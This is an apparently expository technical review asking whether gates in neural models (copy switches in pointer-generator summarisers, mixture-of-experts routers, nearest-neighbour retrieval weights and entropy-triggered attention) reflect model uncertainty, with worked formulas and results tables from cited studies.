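Wilber and colleagues also altered the CNN/DailyMail model's switch while it was writing. They chose a minimum value, $p_{\min}$, and replaced $p_{\text{gen}}$ at every word with

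$$p^*_{\text{gen}} = p_{\min} + (1 - p_{\min})\,p_{\text{gen}}$$

This multiplies the copier's weight by $1 - p_{\min}$. Setting $p_{\min}$ to 0.5 halves that weight everywhere, and setting it to 1 removes the copier.

In the unaltered summary of the Sterling article, he is not ready to sign a new contract and has managed six goals this season. With the copier's weight halved, the model still wrote both statements in the article's words, though it repeated the second. At a quarter of the weight, it began to replace words, using "deal" for "contract" and "scored" for "managed", and it gave his goals first as six and then as three. Without the copier, it wrote that Manchester United would face Manchester City on Saturday, which is not in the article, and described a 19-year-old striker with three or four goals, although Sterling was 20 and had six. It ended with an invitation to click for the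 latest Premier League news. For an article about a disused speed camera, the generator alone produced "warning: graphic content".

These summaries show that the output depended on the copier, but not in proportion to its weight, since halving the weight changed little and removing it changed almost everything. However, the experiment covers a handful of articles, and Wilber and colleagues did not count the false statements. It also doesn't show that words with a naturally high switch are more likely to be false, and the highest natural values occur mostly at full stops.

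Part of the damage may come from how the model was trained. The copier was always available during training and supplied most of the names and numbers, so the generator was trained very little to produce them. A model trained without a copier might invent less than this generator did on its own. Wilber and colleagues did not repeat the intervention on the XSum model, whose switch was already high, but they also found invented statements in its ordinary summaries.

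### The switch changes between training and use

See and colleagues reported that the average $p_{\text{gen}}$ rose from about 0.30 early in training to 0.53 at the end, yet was only 0.17 when the finished model summarised new articles. Boutkan and colleagues trained their own version and found nearly the same gap, 0.54 against 0.18. They then tried several ways of discouraging copying:

| Version | End of training | In use |
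|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Four sets of attention weights | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Copier switched off for a random fifth of summaries | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Penalty on all copying | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Penalty on copying common words | 0.86 | 0.36 |

Switching off the copier at random raised the average only in training. The penalties raised it in both conditions, but the gap remained.

The likely cause, which See and colleagues had already proposed, is that the decoder receives different words in training and in use. In training, the previous word at each step comes from a summary written by a person. Boutkan and colleagues found that 82 percent of the four-word sequences in these summaries do not occur in the article, so copying often fails to supply the next word, and training pushes the switch up. In use, the model wrote the previous word itself. Once it has copied a few words,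 its recent text matches a passage of the article, so the next word is easy to copy and the switch stays low. Only 13 percent of the four-word sequences in the original design's summaries did not occur in the article.

Boutkan and colleagues thought a poorly trained generator also contributed. They suggested fixing this by gradually giving the decoder more of its own words during training, but did not test the idea. Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, had instead discouraged copying when the trained model generated summaries.

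The gap affects how to interpret a single value. A switch of 0.3 is low during training but high in use, even though the network and the formula are the same. In use, the value is also no longer tied to responsibility, because training matches the two, on average, only over summaries that people wrote. Wilber and colleagues calculated their correlations on text the model generated.

### Other copy switches

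Other models have had few tests of this kind, and most of the evidence consists of examples. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) describes a language model that can copy from its last 100 words. The softmax that scores those words has an extra entry, called a sentinel, which acts as the gate. The sentinel's share goes to the ordinary vocabulary. Merity and colleagues explained that the model can shift weight to the vocabulary if the copier "is not confident".

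The arithmetic does not guarantee this. With $z_i$ for the score of each recent word and $z_s$ for the sentinel's, the vocabulary's share is

$$g = \frac{e^{z_s}}{e^{z_s} + \sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

which depends on the sum over the recent words and not on how evenly they share it. Let $e^{z_s}$ be 1. If one word has a value of 10 and the rest have almost nothing, $g$ is 1/11. If ten different words have a value of 1 each, $g$ is also 1/11. The copier is certain in the first case and completely undecided in the second, and the gate is the same.

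Merity and colleagues examined the gate only in selected examples. Some fit their explanation. Before "retailers", for example, the copier spread its attention over several plausible words and the gate gave more weight to the vocabulary. In another example, the model relied on the copier and copied "douglas" from 97 words back, but the correct name was "noriega". They found that the model copied rare names heavily, as they expected, but also common words such as "billion", so rarity does not fully account for the gate either.

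Zeng, Zhi and colleagues (2019), in *Extended Answer and Uncertainty Aware Neural Question Generation*, observed a mismatch directly. Their model writes questions about a paragraph and has a copy switch $P_c$, the counterpart of $1 - p_{\text{gen}}$. They reported many words with a high $P_c$ and a nearly flat copy distribution, meaning that the model put its weight on copying without favouring any particular word. To correct for this, they combined the switch with both entropies, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

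$$u = (1 - P_c)\,H_{\text{gen}} + P_c\,H_{\text{copy}}$$

If $P_c$ is 0.9, the copier's entropy 0.8 and the generator's 0.3, the score $u$ is 0.75, although the switch alone might suggest a confident choice. Zeng and colleagues used $u$ to rank candidate questions. The score does not measure disagreement between the copier and the generator. If each puts all its probability on a different word, $u$ is zero even when the output gives each word half the probability.

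Later tests are scarce partly because copy switches fell out of use. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023) noted in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* that leading pretrained models rarely had one, because their attention layers can already copy. When they added copying mechanisms to GPT-2, predictions improved, but a simpler addition that did not look back at earlier hidden states helped about as much. Most of the benefit came from a more flexible output layer, so a copy mechanism can improve predictions for reasons other than what it retrieves.

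For models without a switch, researchers have to study copying in other ways. Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, measured the entropy of the output of two such summarisers, BART and PEGASUS. On CNN/DailyMail, entropy was high while the model selected a sentence and began to copy it, then low for the rest of that sentence. This is consistent with See and colleagues' claim that sentence beginnings are uncertain, but it can't show whether a gate's value would reflect that uncertainty. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, added vectors to the hidden states of question-answering models to push them toward copying from the prompt or recalling what they had learned in training. They found it easier to induce copying than to restore recall.

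Godey and Artzi (2026) recently revived the copy switch in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, training models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with one. Their gate $c$ is the probability the model gives to a special copy token. A second gate $s$ can move probability back to the vocabulary, so the copier's actual weight is $c(1-s)$. With $c$ at 0.8 and $s$ at 0.5, that weight is 0.4, so plotting only $c$ would overstate it.

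Godey and Artzi also worked out when copying cannot change the most probable word. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the vocabulary distribution's two highest probabilities, the top word is safe whenever

$$(1 - c)(p_1 - p_2) \ge c$$

With $c$ at 0.2 and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, the left side is 0.48 and the copier cannot change the choice. With the same gate and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.08 and the copier might determine the word. The same reasoning applies to any mixture of two distributions, including the 2017 summariser, so reliance in this sense depends on both the gate and how strongly the other source favours one word.

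Godey and Artzi's models predicted better than matching models without a copier at every level of $c$, even where $c$ was close to 0 and the copier contributed almost nothing directly to the prediction. The copier helped mainly during training, by giving the rest of the network a stronger error signal, and most of the benefit disappeared when they blocked that signal. They did not compare the gate with the entropy of either distribution, so the 2021 experiment on two small recurrent models remains the most direct test of whether a copy switch shows uncertainty.

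## Is a model uncertain when its expert router is undecided?

Copy switches have become rare, but most leading open models have routers. Li and Wicker (2026) note in *Variational Routing* that every open model in the top fifty of LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, uses a mixture of experts. Nearly equal router weights may not mean that the model is unsure of its answer.

### From scores to gate entropy

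Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, sets out the steps of a standard router. The router stores one vector $e_i$ for each expert. It scores each expert by the dot product of that vector with the token's hidden state $u$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$l_i = u \cdot e_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

The router then keeps the $k$ largest weights and rescales them to add up to 1 again.

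Gate entropy is the entropy of these weights, usually divided by $\log N$ for $N$ experts so that it lies between 0 and 1. With four experts and scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.920, 0.046, 0.017 and 0.017. Their entropy is about 0.36 using natural logarithms, and dividing by $\log 4 = 1.39$ gives a gate entropy of 0.26, so the router is peaked. If all four scores are equal, every weight is 0.25 and the gate entropy is 1, so the router is flat.

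Some papers use a similar name for a different quantity. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) uses "routing entropy" to mean how evenly a language's tokens, taken together, use the experts. If there are four experts and each of four tokens goes entirely to a different one, this routing entropy is at its maximum, even though each token's gate entropy is 0.

### A flat router as a warning sign

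The argument for treating gate entropy as a measure of uncertainty depends on experts being specialised. If each expert handles a certain kind of input, an input unlike anything in the training data may match no expert well, in which case the router gives the experts similar scores and gate entropy is high. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano give roughly this reason for including gate entropy in a detector of false statements in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026). *GeMoE* (2026), a routing method for models that process images and text, uses gate entropy as a proxy for information gain when it allocates experts to tokens.

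In *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) found high gate entropy on punctuation and on function words such as "the", and described it as low confidence on ambiguous tokens. They did not compare the entropy with the model's errors. Also, the network is predicting the next word while the router processes "the", so high gate entropy there doesn't measure how hard "the" itself was to predict.

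*GEMINUS* (Wan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving system that uses gate entropy to choose which expert plans the route. It has five experts for different types of traffic scene, such as merging and overtaking, and a sixth, general expert trained on all scenes. When gate entropy is below 0.5, the expert with the highest weight plans the route. Otherwise the general expert does. In simulated driving, adding the general expert and this rule raised the share of routes completed successfully from 32.3 to 37.7 percent. Of the thresholds tested from 0 to 1, 0.5 gave the best driving score.

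This shows that using the general expert some of the time helped, but not that gate entropy was a good guide to when to use it. Handing over the same share of scenes at random would test that. Wan and colleagues' figures include many confident mistakes. In scenes where the car should give way, the router identified the scene type correctly only 2.9 percent of the time, and the general expert took over in 6.7 percent of cases. About 91 percent went to an expert for the wrong type of scene with gate entropy below the threshold. Wan and colleagues suggest this happened because the training data contained few such scenes and the single front camera cannot see vehicles approaching from behind.

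Even so, this router's weights are more likely than most routers' weights to measure uncertainty. Its training examples are labeled by scene type, so its weights are a classifier's probabilities, and their entropy measures uncertainty about the scene type. A language model's router, by contrast, is trained without labels for the correct expert.

### When the experts agree

Gate entropy depends only on the weights the router gives the experts, but the model's output also depends on what the experts compute. In a simple example, two experts each give probabilities for two answers, and the model mixes those probabilities using the router's weights. All entropies are in bits, with a maximum of 1.

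| Router weights | Expert A | Expert B | Gate entropy | Output | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.05) | 1 | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.29 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.95) | 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 1 |

In the top row, the router weights both experts equally, but the output is confident because both favour the same answer. Any other weights would give the same output. In the middle row, the experts disagree, and the output is as uncertain as it can be. In the bottom row, the router puts all its weight on one expert, but that expert gives the answers equal probability, so the output is still uncertain.

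The same holds for experts that produce vectors or plain numbers. For a prediction $F = \sum_m a_m f_m$ with weights $a_m$ and a target $y$, *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* uses a standard identity to split the squared error into two parts:

$$(F - y)^2 = \sum_m a_m (f_m - y)^2 - \sum_m a_m (F - f_m)^2$$

The first part is the experts' average error, and the second is their disagreement with the blend. If the experts agree, the second part is zero and the weights have no effect on the first. If they disagree, a router that weights them equally can be the best choice. For example, with a target of 10 and experts that predict 6 and 14, equal weights give 10, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 6.8.

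### What else moves gate entropy

A router's softmax divides all the scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into weights. The scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0 gave a gate entropy of 0.26 at a temperature of 1. The same scores give 0.71 at a temperature of 2 and 0.02 at 0.5. The ranking of the experts is the same at all three temperatures. If the router keeps only the top expert and rescales its weight to 1, the model's output is also the same.

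Shihab and colleagues' model has a dial that multiplies all the scores, so it works like the inverse of a temperature. They changed it in a finished model with eight experts:

| Dial | Effective number of experts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 18.4 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 18.3 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 19.0 |

Between 0.5 and 2, the router went from using about five experts to about two, and prediction quality barely changed. Average gate entropy also differs between routing methods that predict about equally well. In the same paper, a standard router that keeps two experts had an average entropy of 1.12 nats and a perplexity of 18.7, while a design in which experts select tokens had an entropy of 1.71 nats and a perplexity of 18.9. The maximum entropy for eight experts is 2.08 nats.

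Many routers also train with a load-balancing penalty, which discourages them from sending most tokens to a few experts. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* adds this term to the loss:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sum_m u_m^2 - 1/M}{1 - 1/M}$$

where $u_m$ is the average weight of expert $m$ over a batch of examples, $M$ is the number of experts and $\lambda$ is 0.2. If four experts have average weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. The router can remove it by giving every example equal weights, or by sending each example to a single expert and using all four equally often. Gate entropy is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and the penalty does not distinguish them. A router may therefore become flatter just to balance the load, even if the inputs are easy.

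Duplicate experts can also raise a router's entropy without changing the output. Suppose a router gives three experts weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which is an entropy of 0.57 bits. If the first expert had an exact copy, the router might give each of the two 0.45. The entropy would rise to 1.47 bits, but the output would stay the same because it depends only on the two copies' combined weight. An expert's weight also depends on the other experts' scores, so *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses the raw score instead to measure how well a token matches an expert.

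The top-$k$ cut-off can change which of two tokens has the higher gate entropy. For example, one token might have weights of 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10, and another 0.40, 0.22, 0.19 and 0.19. Over all four experts, the second token has the higher entropy, 0.96 against 0.86. If the router keeps two experts and rescales their weights, the first token has the higher entropy, 1.00 against 0.94. Researchers therefore need to specify whether they calculated gate entropy before or after the cut-off.

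The cut-off also makes the choice of experts unstable when scores are close. *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) interprets high gate entropy in this narrower sense, as a sign that a small disturbance could change which experts run. Li tested this by adding a little noise to the router's input in a model that runs 8 of 40 experts. The sets chosen with and without noise had an average overlap of 0.65 (the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either), so about six of the eight experts stayed the same. The model's answer need not change if the new experts compute much the same thing as the ones they replace.

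*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that gate entropy also falls from the early to the late layers in every language, and more steeply in languages other than English. The paper suggests this is likely because only a few experts in the final layers specialise in producing other languages, while more are suited to English. If so, higher gate entropy on English text would reflect a wider choice of suitable experts rather than greater difficulty.

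### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

In *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025) compared gate entropy with other measures of uncertainty in a system that labels every pixel of a traffic scene. They trained one expert on urban roads and one on highways, then trained a gate to mix the two experts' probabilities. For unfamiliar inputs, they used 1,421 images from a third group, labelled "ambiguous", which they had left out of training.

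They calculated three measures from the experts' predictions. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the combined prediction. Mutual information is that entropy minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, so it is high when experts are certain of different answers. In the table of two experts above, mutual information is 0 in the top row and 0.71 in the middle row. Expert variance is the average squared difference between each expert's probabilities and the system's final probabilities.

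Of the three measures, predictive entropy was the most consistently well calibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar images, mutual information was less reliable, and expert variance was the worst. But when Pavlitska and colleagues corrupted familiar images with blur, noise and other effects, expert variance best separated accurate from inaccurate regions. Gate entropy hardly differed between familiar and unfamiliar scenes, even though the gate had learned to separate urban roads from highways and the unfamiliar scenes were ambiguous between such categories. Fonseca and colleagues cite this study as evidence that signals from a mixture of experts capture a model's lack of knowledge. That claim fits the measures based on the experts' predictions better than it fits gate entropy.

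Li ran a similar test on Granite 3.1, a language model with 3 billion parameters. After training it further on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Li checked whether each measure could distinguish those questions from four other sets. Li scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar question gets a higher value than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means that familiar questions tend to get the higher values.

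| Unfamiliar questions | Gate entropy | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Easier school science | 0.612 | 0.611 |
| Harder school science | 0.633 | 0.687 |
| Law | 0.683 | 0.783 |
| Medicine | 0.679 | 0.762 |

Gate entropy carries some information, since all four of its scores are above chance. But it does as well as output entropy only on the set most like the training questions, and does clearly worse on the other three. Output entropy is also available in any language model, with or without a router.

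### Tests on errors

Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting mistakes, because a model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly. Fonseca and colleagues tested the detection of mistakes. Two models, OLMoE and Gemma 4, answered questions from five datasets, and a third language model marked the false or unsupported parts of each answer. The AUROC here is the probability that a false answer or token gets a higher value than a sound one.

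| Measure | OLMoE, answers | OLMoE, tokens | Gemma 4, answers | Gemma 4, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate entropy | 0.565 | 0.574 | 0.327 | 0.446 |
| Output entropy | 0.381 | 0.639 | 0.604 | 0.541 |
| Entropy of expert usage | 0.613 | 0.574 | 0.884 | 0.591 |
| Trained detector | 0.882 | 0.736 | 0.912 | 0.753 |

Gate entropy predicted wrong answers slightly better than chance in OLMoE but worse than chance in Gemma 4. Flatter routing in Gemma 4 was associated with correct answers, so treating it as a warning would have been counterproductive. Gate entropy beat output entropy only on OLMoE's answers, where higher output entropy was associated with correct answers.

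The entropy of expert usage did much better on Gemma 4's answers. It measures how evenly the model has used its experts in the answer so far. Part of its success may come from answer length, because longer answers tend to involve more experts and have more chances to include something false. The trained detector combines the router's signals with others from the hidden states and attention, so its high scores show that a model's internal signals together can reveal errors, but not how much the router contributes. HaluNet, an earlier detector without router signals, scored 0.851 and 0.901 on the two models' answers.

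*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) found more favourable evidence. Steps in a model's reasoning tended to be more reliable when they had more routing mass, both overall and in the part the paper calls the "head", and less reliable when routing varied more within the step. The paper combines these statistics into a score that is not based on gate entropy. It rescales each statistic within a single solution, so the score can rank that solution's steps but cannot compare different solutions.

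These correlations don't show whether routing entropy adds information beyond the model's own confidence. Hard inputs could both spread the router's weights evenly and make the output uncertain, in which case gate entropy would be a weaker copy of information already in the output. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*, using image classifiers that route over earlier layers instead of experts. Each layer learns weights that set how much it takes from each earlier layer's output. The researchers grouped test images by the model's confidence and, within each group, compared accuracy between images with low and high routing entropy.

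The difference was larger than chance would usually produce in one of 30 trained models ($p = 0.038$) and borderline in a second. Chance alone would produce about 1.5 such results in 30 tests, and neither result appeared again when Liang and colleagues trained the same designs from other random starting points.

Liang and colleagues also trained predictors of whether an answer was correct, using 24 of the models. A predictor given both confidence and the routing entropy of every layer did worse than one given confidence alone. It did better than one given confidence and shuffled entropies from other images, but shuffling breaks the link between routing and confidence, so this result does not show that routing adds new information. The test could have missed a weak effect. When they added an artificial effect of known size to simulated data, the predictor recovered only 24 to 59 percent of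 it.

### Retraining a router to be probabilistic

The routers discussed so far compute one score for each expert. Li, and later Li and Wicker, instead retrained routers to represent a range of possible scores. In their most successful version, a small added network uses the token's hidden state to predict a correction to each score, how uncertain each score is, and how the uncertainties are related. The router draws 35 sets of scores from this distribution, averages the resulting weights and keeps the top experts as usual.

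Training encourages the model to predict the correct answer while keeping the distribution close to a standard one with a variance of 1 for every score. The variance can therefore shrink where precise routing helps the prediction and stay near 1 elsewhere. Unlike gate entropy, this variance represents uncertainty in the training objective itself.

On the medical questions, the total variance of the scores detected unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.692 for the gate entropy of the same retrained router. Li and Wicker conclude that the variance is a better signal than the entropy of the prediction, but their main comparison is with gate entropy. Li's thesis reports the same figures for this router, along with an AUROC of 0.853 for its output entropy. Across the three retrained routers for which Li reports a variance, output entropy equals or beats the variance on all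 four sets of questions.

Another version learns a temperature for each token. The temperature scored 0.512 on the medical questions, no better than chance, which Li attributes to training that ignored the term meant to keep it informative. The thesis and the later paper report different scores for this router's gate entropy on the medical questions, 0.683 and 0.834 respectively, although their figures for the other routers match. It is therefore unclear whether learning a temperature makes gate entropy useful.

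Retraining did bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. On OpenBookQA, the most successful router reduced the average gap between the two from 0.252 to 0.015, while accuracy fell only from 74.6 to 74.0 percent. When Li trained and tested the model on medical questions instead, the gap fell from 0.183 to 0.022, but accuracy dropped from 55.0 to 49.4 percent. Changing how a router works can make a model's confidence more trustworthy without making gate entropy a good measure of that confidence. In the test of unfamiliar medical questions, the score for output entropy rose from 0.762 to 0.853, while the score for gate entropy rose only from 0.679 to 0.692.

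## Can a gate be designed to measure confidence?

Researchers usually have to study a learned gate after training to find out what it depends on. A designer can instead choose a quantity in advance, such as an entropy or a distance, and compute the gate from it with a fixed formula. This guarantees what the gate depends on, but the quantity may not predict errors, and a gate value of 0.8 may mean something different on new text than on the text used to tune the formula.

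### The nearest-neighbour language model

Many gates of this sort belong to the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, which adds a datastore to a finished language model without further training. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, describe how it works. The model reads a collection of text and, at each word, stores its hidden state as a key and the word that came next as a value. To predict a new word, it compares its current hidden state with the stored keys and finds the nearest ones. Each of these neighbours votes for its stored word $v_i$, and a neighbour at distance $d_i$ counts in proportion to $e^{-d_i}$:

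$$P_{\text{kNN}}(w) \propto \sum_{i:\,v_i = w} e^{-d_i}$$

If two neighbours at a distance of 1 vote for "Paris" and one at a distance of 2 votes for "Lyon", "Paris" gets a probability of 0.84. The model then mixes this distribution with its own, weighting the retrieved one by $\lambda$ and its own by $1-\lambda$.

A datastore built from the model's own training text lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 on Wikitext-103, a benchmark made of Wikipedia articles. The model retrieved 1,024 neighbours for each word and used a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.25. A fixed $\lambda$ is the same whether a word has excellent matches or none, so several groups have tried to compute $\lambda$ for each word.

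### Setting the weight from a measure

Bakhtin and colleagues (2018) designed only part of their gate, which weights a neural model against a table of word sequences. They chose its 15 inputs, including the entropies of both distributions, the position in the sentence, and ten coefficients that reflect how often word sequences occurred in the training text, but a small network learned how to combine them. On validation text, a linear combination reached a perplexity of 30.75, and a network that also kept track of earlier words reached 29.85, so the result depends on how the gate combines its inputs as well as on which inputs it uses.

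Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a gate on the neural model's hidden state, so it had to learn any useful measure from that. On the test text, this gate lowered perplexity by only 0.08 compared with a fixed weight, while the gate given chosen inputs lowered it by 1.1. The researchers had warned that a hidden state may no longer contain the relevant information and that its many numbers require more training data.

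Drozdov and colleagues based $\lambda$ on the similarity between the current context and its nearest neighbour. They sorted the words of a validation text by this similarity, split them into 32 equal groups, and searched for the best $\lambda$ in each. A new word gets the $\lambda$ of the group that matches its similarity. Perplexity fell from 16.12 to 15.50. They chose the similarity measure by hand but still set the weights by minimising the loss. The best $\lambda$ in each group is roughly the average responsibility of the retrieved distribution, so it has the same meaning as a trained mixing weight.

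Similarity was a good guide to when retrieval helped on Wikipedia, largely because the datastore contained near-copies of the text to be predicted. When Drozdov and colleagues removed passages from the datastore that shared eight or more consecutive words with the evaluation text, the advantage of adapting $\lambda$ shrank from 0.62 to 0.02 in perplexity (18.03 with the adaptive weight and 18.05 with the fixed one). On a collection of books, where passages repeat less, the advantage fell from 0.35 to 0.19.

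A different measure compares the neighbours with each other. In their system NEST, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, use the squared distances to the nearest and farthest of the 1,024 neighbours:

$$\lambda = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\frac{\min_i d_i^2}{\max_i d_i^2} - \alpha\right)\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the language model's weight, so a lower value gives the datastore more weight. With the Wikipedia settings, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.1$, squared distances of 10 and 100 give a ratio of 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of 0.12, which leaves 0.88 for the datastore. Squared distances of 1,000 and 10,000 give the same weights, although every neighbour is much farther away. If all 1,024 neighbours are excellent matches at nearly the same distance, as might happen with a stock phrase, the ratio is close to 1 and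 the datastore gets almost no weight.

The formula still worked better than a constant weight. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it raised the word overlap between generated and original Wikipedia text from 20.1 to 24.7 and a factual accuracy score for generated biographies from 34.8 to 41.6. The share of general-knowledge responses that contained a correct answer rose from 40.8 to 44.4 percent. For legal text, however, Li and colleagues changed $\alpha$ to 0.2. A ratio of 0.25 gives the datastore a weight of 0.62 under the Wikipedia setting and 0.38 under the legal one, so the same ratio can favor either source depending on $\alpha$.

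The simplest formula uses only the distance $d_0$ to the nearest neighbour. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Scalable Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, give the retrieved distribution a weight of

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_0}{\tau}\right)$$

With their $\tau$ of 100, a neighbour at a distance of 10 gets a weight of 0.9, and one farther away than 100 gets zero. They translated German texts from four fields into English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. When the system retrieved two example sentences per input, the gate raised the average score from 39.6 to 45.4. On translations of the Koran, however, the gate lowered the score from 18.4 to 17.6 with two examples and from 20.5 to 19.5 with 16. The same distance may justify less trust in retrieval for scripture than for technical manuals.

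Biau and Boyer average over all $k$ neighbours in what they call a retrieval-trust weight:

$$w = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-d_j^2}$$

This weight is close to 1 when the neighbours are near the query and falls toward 0 as they move away. It sets the distance penalty in their all-or-nothing gate, which adds $\zeta\,(1-w)$, where $\zeta$ is a constant, to the memory's expected loss before comparing the two sources. The expected losses depend on the true probabilities of the answers, which a working system would have to estimate.

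Biau and Boyer tested the gate on images of handwritten digits, using a classifier trained on partly random labels and a memory that held the correct ones. The gated system identified 95.4 percent of test images correctly, compared with 94.4 percent for the memory alone and 93.3 percent for the classifier alone. The test set had 540 images, so the gated system identified about five more than the memory alone. The comparison also does not separate the effect of $w$ from that of the expected losses.

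### Close neighbours that are all wrong

In the distance-based formulas, wrong labels in the memory leave the trust weight unchanged, a weakness Biau and Boyer point out in their own. Suppose a model with a datastore of articles from 2006 has to continue "The tallest building in the world is the". The three nearest entries lie at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and all continue with "Taipei", because Taipei 101 held the record at the time, so the retrieved distribution gives "Taipei" a probability of 1. The language model, which learned from later text, gives "Burj", for the Burj Khalifa, 0.90 and "Taipei" 0.05.

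The trust weight is $(e^{-0.04} + e^{-0.09} + e^{-0.16})/3 = 0.91$. The nearest-distance formula gives $\lambda = 0.9$ with $\tau = 2$, which suits these small distances. The ratio formula, with its Wikipedia settings, compares 0.04 with 0.16 and gives the datastore a weight of 0.62.

| How the datastore's weight is set | Weight | "Taipei" | "Burj" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No datastore | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
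| Ratio of nearest to farthest | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Distance to the nearest | 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.09 |

Both formulas turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If an editor changed all three entries to "Burj", the distances and weights would stay the same. Adding the entropy of the retrieved distribution to either formula would not help, because the neighbours agree completely in both versions.

Comparing the datastore with the language model would at least reveal the conflict. Biau and Boyer do this with the score $w\,(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability the language model gives to the neighbours' top answer. In this example, the score is 0.91 × 0.95 = 0.86. They interpret a high score as a risk that the language model is making something up, but here the language model is right and the datastore is out of date.

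### A gate that opens when the model is uncertain

Distance describes the memory. A designer can also compute a gate from the model's own prediction, as Zheng and Shani (2026), in *When to Think Fast and Slow?*, do in a system called AMOR. It starts with a recurrent network, which compresses all earlier text into a state of fixed size. Three attention blocks follow, which can look back at every earlier token but cost more to run. Each block turns its input into a distribution over the vocabulary, computes its entropy $H_t$ on the scale from 0 to 1, and sets its gate:

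$$g_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } H_t > \mu + 0.2\,s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are running averages of the median and standard deviation of the entropy during training. Zheng and Shani chose the factor 0.2 so that each block would open on about 40 percent of tokens, and they freeze the threshold after training. An open gate therefore means the model is unsure, whereas a high gate on a memory is often taken as a sign that the model is sure.

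Training sends no gradient back through the entropy, so it can change the model's predictions to reduce the loss, but it can't raise or lower the entropy merely to open or close a block. It can do that with a learned gate by adjusting the gate's weights.

AMOR, however, measures the entropy of intermediate predictions, which can differ greatly from the uncertainty of its final output. In the largest version that uses a Mamba2 recurrent network (1.5 billion parameters), the median entropy at the first block was 0.934. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, that is as uncertain as an even choice among about 59,000 of them. The finished model's perplexity on the same kind of text was 13.3, comparable to an even choice among 13. The prediction at the first block is thus nearly flat, and Zheng and Shani describe no loss that would train it to be accurate. The standard deviation of its entropy was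 only 0.028, so small differences decide whether the block opens. Zheng and Shani leave open whether calibrating these entropies would improve the gate.

The gate does open more often on types of text that are harder to predict. It opened on 37–43 percent of tokens in educational web pages like those used for training, 64–69 percent in books and 97–99 percent in computer code. For the Mamba2 version, perplexity on passages of about 3,000 tokens rose in the same order, from 13 to 38 to 89. But a threshold tuned to web pages leaves the gate open almost everywhere in code, so it can't separate harder tokens from easier ones there.

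It is less clear that the entropy gate opens on the tokens where attention helps most. When Zheng and Shani replaced the gate with an untrained random one, the average score on three tests of retrieving information from the prompt fell from 30.4 to 9.8 percent. They did not match how often the two gates opened, so the fall could reflect fewer openings instead of worse choices. In smaller models with a slightly different layout, versions with the entropy gate averaged 38.9 and 39.9 percent on common-sense questions, and versions whose attention was always on averaged 38.9 and 39.5. The gated and always-on versions also differed in how they started training and how they added the attention output. The gate may save computation without reducing accuracy, but these results don't show that it opens where the model is wrong. Zheng and Shani note that it can stay closed when the model is confidently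 wrong.

### Predictors trained on correctness

Researchers can train a separate predictor on answers labelled right or wrong, instead of assuming that an internal number measures confidence. *Lookback Lens* (2024) applies this idea to attention weights, which are mixing weights because each head divides a total of 1 among the tokens it reads. Its predictor detects statements that the supplied source text does not support, using the share of attention that goes to that text rather than to the text generated so far. This can work even if attention is a poor explanation of the output, because the labels determine which heads matter and in which direction. For example, a low share might indicate an unsupported statement only in some heads.

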